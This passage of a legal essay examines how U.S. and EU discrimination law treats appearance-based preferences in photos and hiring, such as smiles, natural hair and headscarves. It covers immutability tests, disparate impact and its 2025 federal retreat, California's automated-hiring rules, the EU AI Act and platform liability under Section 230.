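In gay-rights cases, many courts adopted a newer definition of immutability, which covers any trait so central to a person's identity that nobody should have to change it, even if changing it would be easy. This definition would protect a believer's headscarf and perhaps natural hair, but not an unsmiling face, because few people would consider not smiling central to who they are.

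Clarke also rejects the newer test. It requires judges to decide which traits matter most to a person, and it leaves out traits that people don't value or that others look down on. Someone who would like to lose weight can hardly claim that being heavy is central to her identity, but an employer who rejects her for it may still be treating her unfairly. Clarke examines weight, pregnancy and criminal records, and concludes that both the older and newer tests distract from the law's purpose of targeting unreasonable and systemic bias.

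Her approach distinguishes natural hair from smiles regardless of how easy either is to change. Employers in several industries have treated natural hair as unprofessional, and Black women face other disadvantages at work, so the bias is systemic. Smiles are an unreasonable guide to repayment on Kiva, but it's less clear that a preference for them is part of a wider pattern of disadvantage for men. The preference could become systemic if many sites used the same AI model to judge photos.

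"Systemic" is also hard to define, and one platform's records can't show whether its users' preferences are common elsewhere. But the question is at least about the harm a preference does, which researchers can study. It is much harder for an outsider to check whether a trait is central to someone's identity.

### Smiles, straightened hair and headscarves

The arguments about choice are clearer when we separate how burdensome a change is, what it means to the person and who has to make it.

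| Request | Practical cost | What the person gives up | Who has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | A new photo | Usually little | On Kiva, 23% of women and 67% of men |
| Straighten natural hair | Repeated treatment, expense and possible harm | For many, a visible tie to their race | Mostly Black people, and women above all |
| Remove an Islamic headscarf | Almost nothing | For a believer, a religious duty | Muslim women |

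A request to remove a headscarf is the easiest to meet in practical terms, so a court that asked only whether a believer could physically take it off would miss her religious objection entirely.

The last column matters too. On a site that favours smiles, many women and many men would have to change something. Most users already comply with a preference for bare heads, but the few who don't would have to give up a great deal. Saying that the rule is the same for everyone is a weaker defence when nearly all the people who have to change belong to one group.

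Every row has exceptions, and a platform can't tell from a photo how much a change would burden a particular person. It would therefore be safer to leave hair texture and religious dress out of both rankings and advice, and to keep advice about smiling optional. Advice is also easier to defend than ranking, because a user who can't or won't follow it isn't ranked lower for that reason alone.

### Disparate impact and the federal retreat

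Under Title VII, workers can challenge a neutral practice that shuts out one protected group more than others. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the workers can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. An employer would struggle to justify favouring smiling applicants for a warehouse job, but would have a better case for a receptionist job.

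Whether a person can change the feature can still matter in these cases. In *Garcia v. Spun Steak* (1993), a federal appeals court ruled that a company's English-only rule had no disparate impact on bilingual workers, because they could easily comply. In *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993), another appeals court ruled against a ban on beards at Domino's because of its effect on Black men whose skin condition prevented them from shaving. The judges in the beard case took the difficulty of complying seriously, unlike the judge in *Rogers*. Most people who don't smile in their photos seem more like the bilingual workers, but those with facial paralysis are much like the men who couldn't shave.

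Since April 2025, the federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. That month, President Trump told agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The EEOC then decided to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September 2025. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from its fair-lending rules, and in December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

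Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. States can also enforce their own laws. But proving that a ranking system disadvantages a group requires data and statistical experts, which a rejected applicant now has to find without the EEOC's help. Losing that help matters most for small, widespread effects like those of photo style, where each person loses too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

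### California's rules on automated hiring

California has moved in the other direction. Its Civil Rights Council adopted rules on automated decisions in employment that took effect on October 1, 2025. They cover software that makes or helps make decisions about hiring, promotion and other benefits of employment, including software that analyses facial expressions in online interviews. Employers may not use such software, or a proxy, in a way that discriminates on a protected basis, unless they have a valid legal defence.

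The rules define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected basis. This definition does not depend on whether the person could change the characteristic. It also does not specify how close the correlation must be. On the example site, the correlation between sex and smiling is 0.44, and a court could reasonably decide either way on whether smiling is a proxy for sex. Dreadlocks or a headscarf would be much easier to classify.

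However, an employer can't avoid the rules just by arguing that a smile isn't a proxy. The rules include a specific warning that a system that analyses facial expressions or tone of voice may discriminate by race, national origin, gender or disability. The employer may have to offer an applicant with a disability another way to be assessed. The rules apply to employers and those who act for them, but not to people choosing a borrower or a place to stay.

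### Headscarves and indirect discrimination in the EU

Under EU law, a neutral rule that puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, and it is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The definition does not require that the rule concern a feature people cannot change.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has applied this test to headscarves. In *Achbita* (2017), a Belgian security company dismissed a Muslim receptionist under a rule against visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief. The Court held that the rule wasn't direct discrimination, because it applied to every belief, but that it could be indirect discrimination. The company could justify the rule if it consistently followed a policy of neutrality towards customers and limited the ban to staff who dealt with them. The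 receptionist's ability to take off her scarf did not end the case, though it might have in an American court that required an immutable trait.

In *Bougnaoui*, decided the same day, a French company had dismissed a software engineer after a customer asked for "no veil next time". The Court held that a customer's wishes are not a genuine occupational requirement that could excuse direct discrimination. In *WABE* (2021), it made neutrality rules harder to defend by requiring employers to show a real need for them. It also held that a ban limited to large, conspicuous signs may be direct discrimination, because it singles out beliefs that require a head covering.

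An employer in the EU who favoured smiling applicants would face the same kind of test for sex discrimination. The applicant would have to show that the preference puts men at a particular disadvantage, and the employer would then have to justify it. How easily people can smile would probably affect whether the preference was proportionate, but it wouldn't decide the case on its own.

EU law also limits software that interprets expressions. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Under its preamble, detecting a smile doesn't count as recognising an emotion unless the system uses the smile to infer one. A hiring tool that recorded "smiling" might therefore be lawful where one that recorded "happy" was not, even if both favoured the same applicants.

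The protection covers fewer traits outside employment. EU directives forbid discrimination by race and sex in the supply of goods and services, but those on religion, age and disability mainly cover work. A holiday host who lost bookings because she wears a headscarf would generally have to rely on national law.

### When users do the choosing

Discrimination law mostly binds employers, landlords, lenders and businesses, not their customers. A guest who picks one host over another because of a smile breaks no law. But in the United States, a client who refuses to hire a freelancer because of race may violate Section 1981, a federal law that gives people of every race the same right to make contracts. The freelancer would have to prove that race itself was the reason, so a preference for smiles wouldn't be enough, even if it favoured one race.

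It is also hard to hold an American platform responsible for its users' choices, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most liability for content that other people provide. In 2008, a federal appeals court clarified the limits of this protection in a case about Roommates.com, which made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then filtered matches by their answers. The court ruled that the site was immune for what users wrote in an open comments box, but not for those questions and filters. The site won in 2012 because the court decided that housing discrimination law doesn't cover the choice of a roommate.

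A page that only lets users upload a photo resembles the comments box. Scoring the photos for smiles and ranking people by the score looks more like the filters, because the platform has chosen what to reward. A recommender that has learned from users' clicks to favour smiles falls somewhere between the two. In 2024, an appeals court held in a case against TikTok that a platform's recommendations can be its own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect, but other courts have read the immunity more broadly.

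A platform that loses immunity is liable only if someone shows that a discrimination law covers the transaction and that the ranking violates it. In 2022, Meta settled a case in which the Justice Department alleged that Meta's software delivered housing adverts unequally by race and sex. Meta agreed to build a system to reduce the differences. A federal judge in California allowed a rejected job applicant to sue Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers, on the theory that the company acts as the employers' agent.

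American courts have rejected employers' argument that they were only giving customers what they wanted, and platforms may make a similar argument about their users. In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), an appeals court ruled that passengers' preference for women did not excuse an airline for hiring only women as cabin crew. But the airline had excluded men outright, while a platform that ranks by smiles can say that its users like a style rather than a sex. The dispute would then be about the ranking's effects, and federal agencies have stopped pursuing claims of that kind.

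The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work can also protect self-employed people, which could help freelancers who find work online. The Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms to state the main criteria their recommender systems use. If one of these platforms ranked people largely by whether they smiled, it would have to tell them, so they would at least know which preference they were expected to meet.
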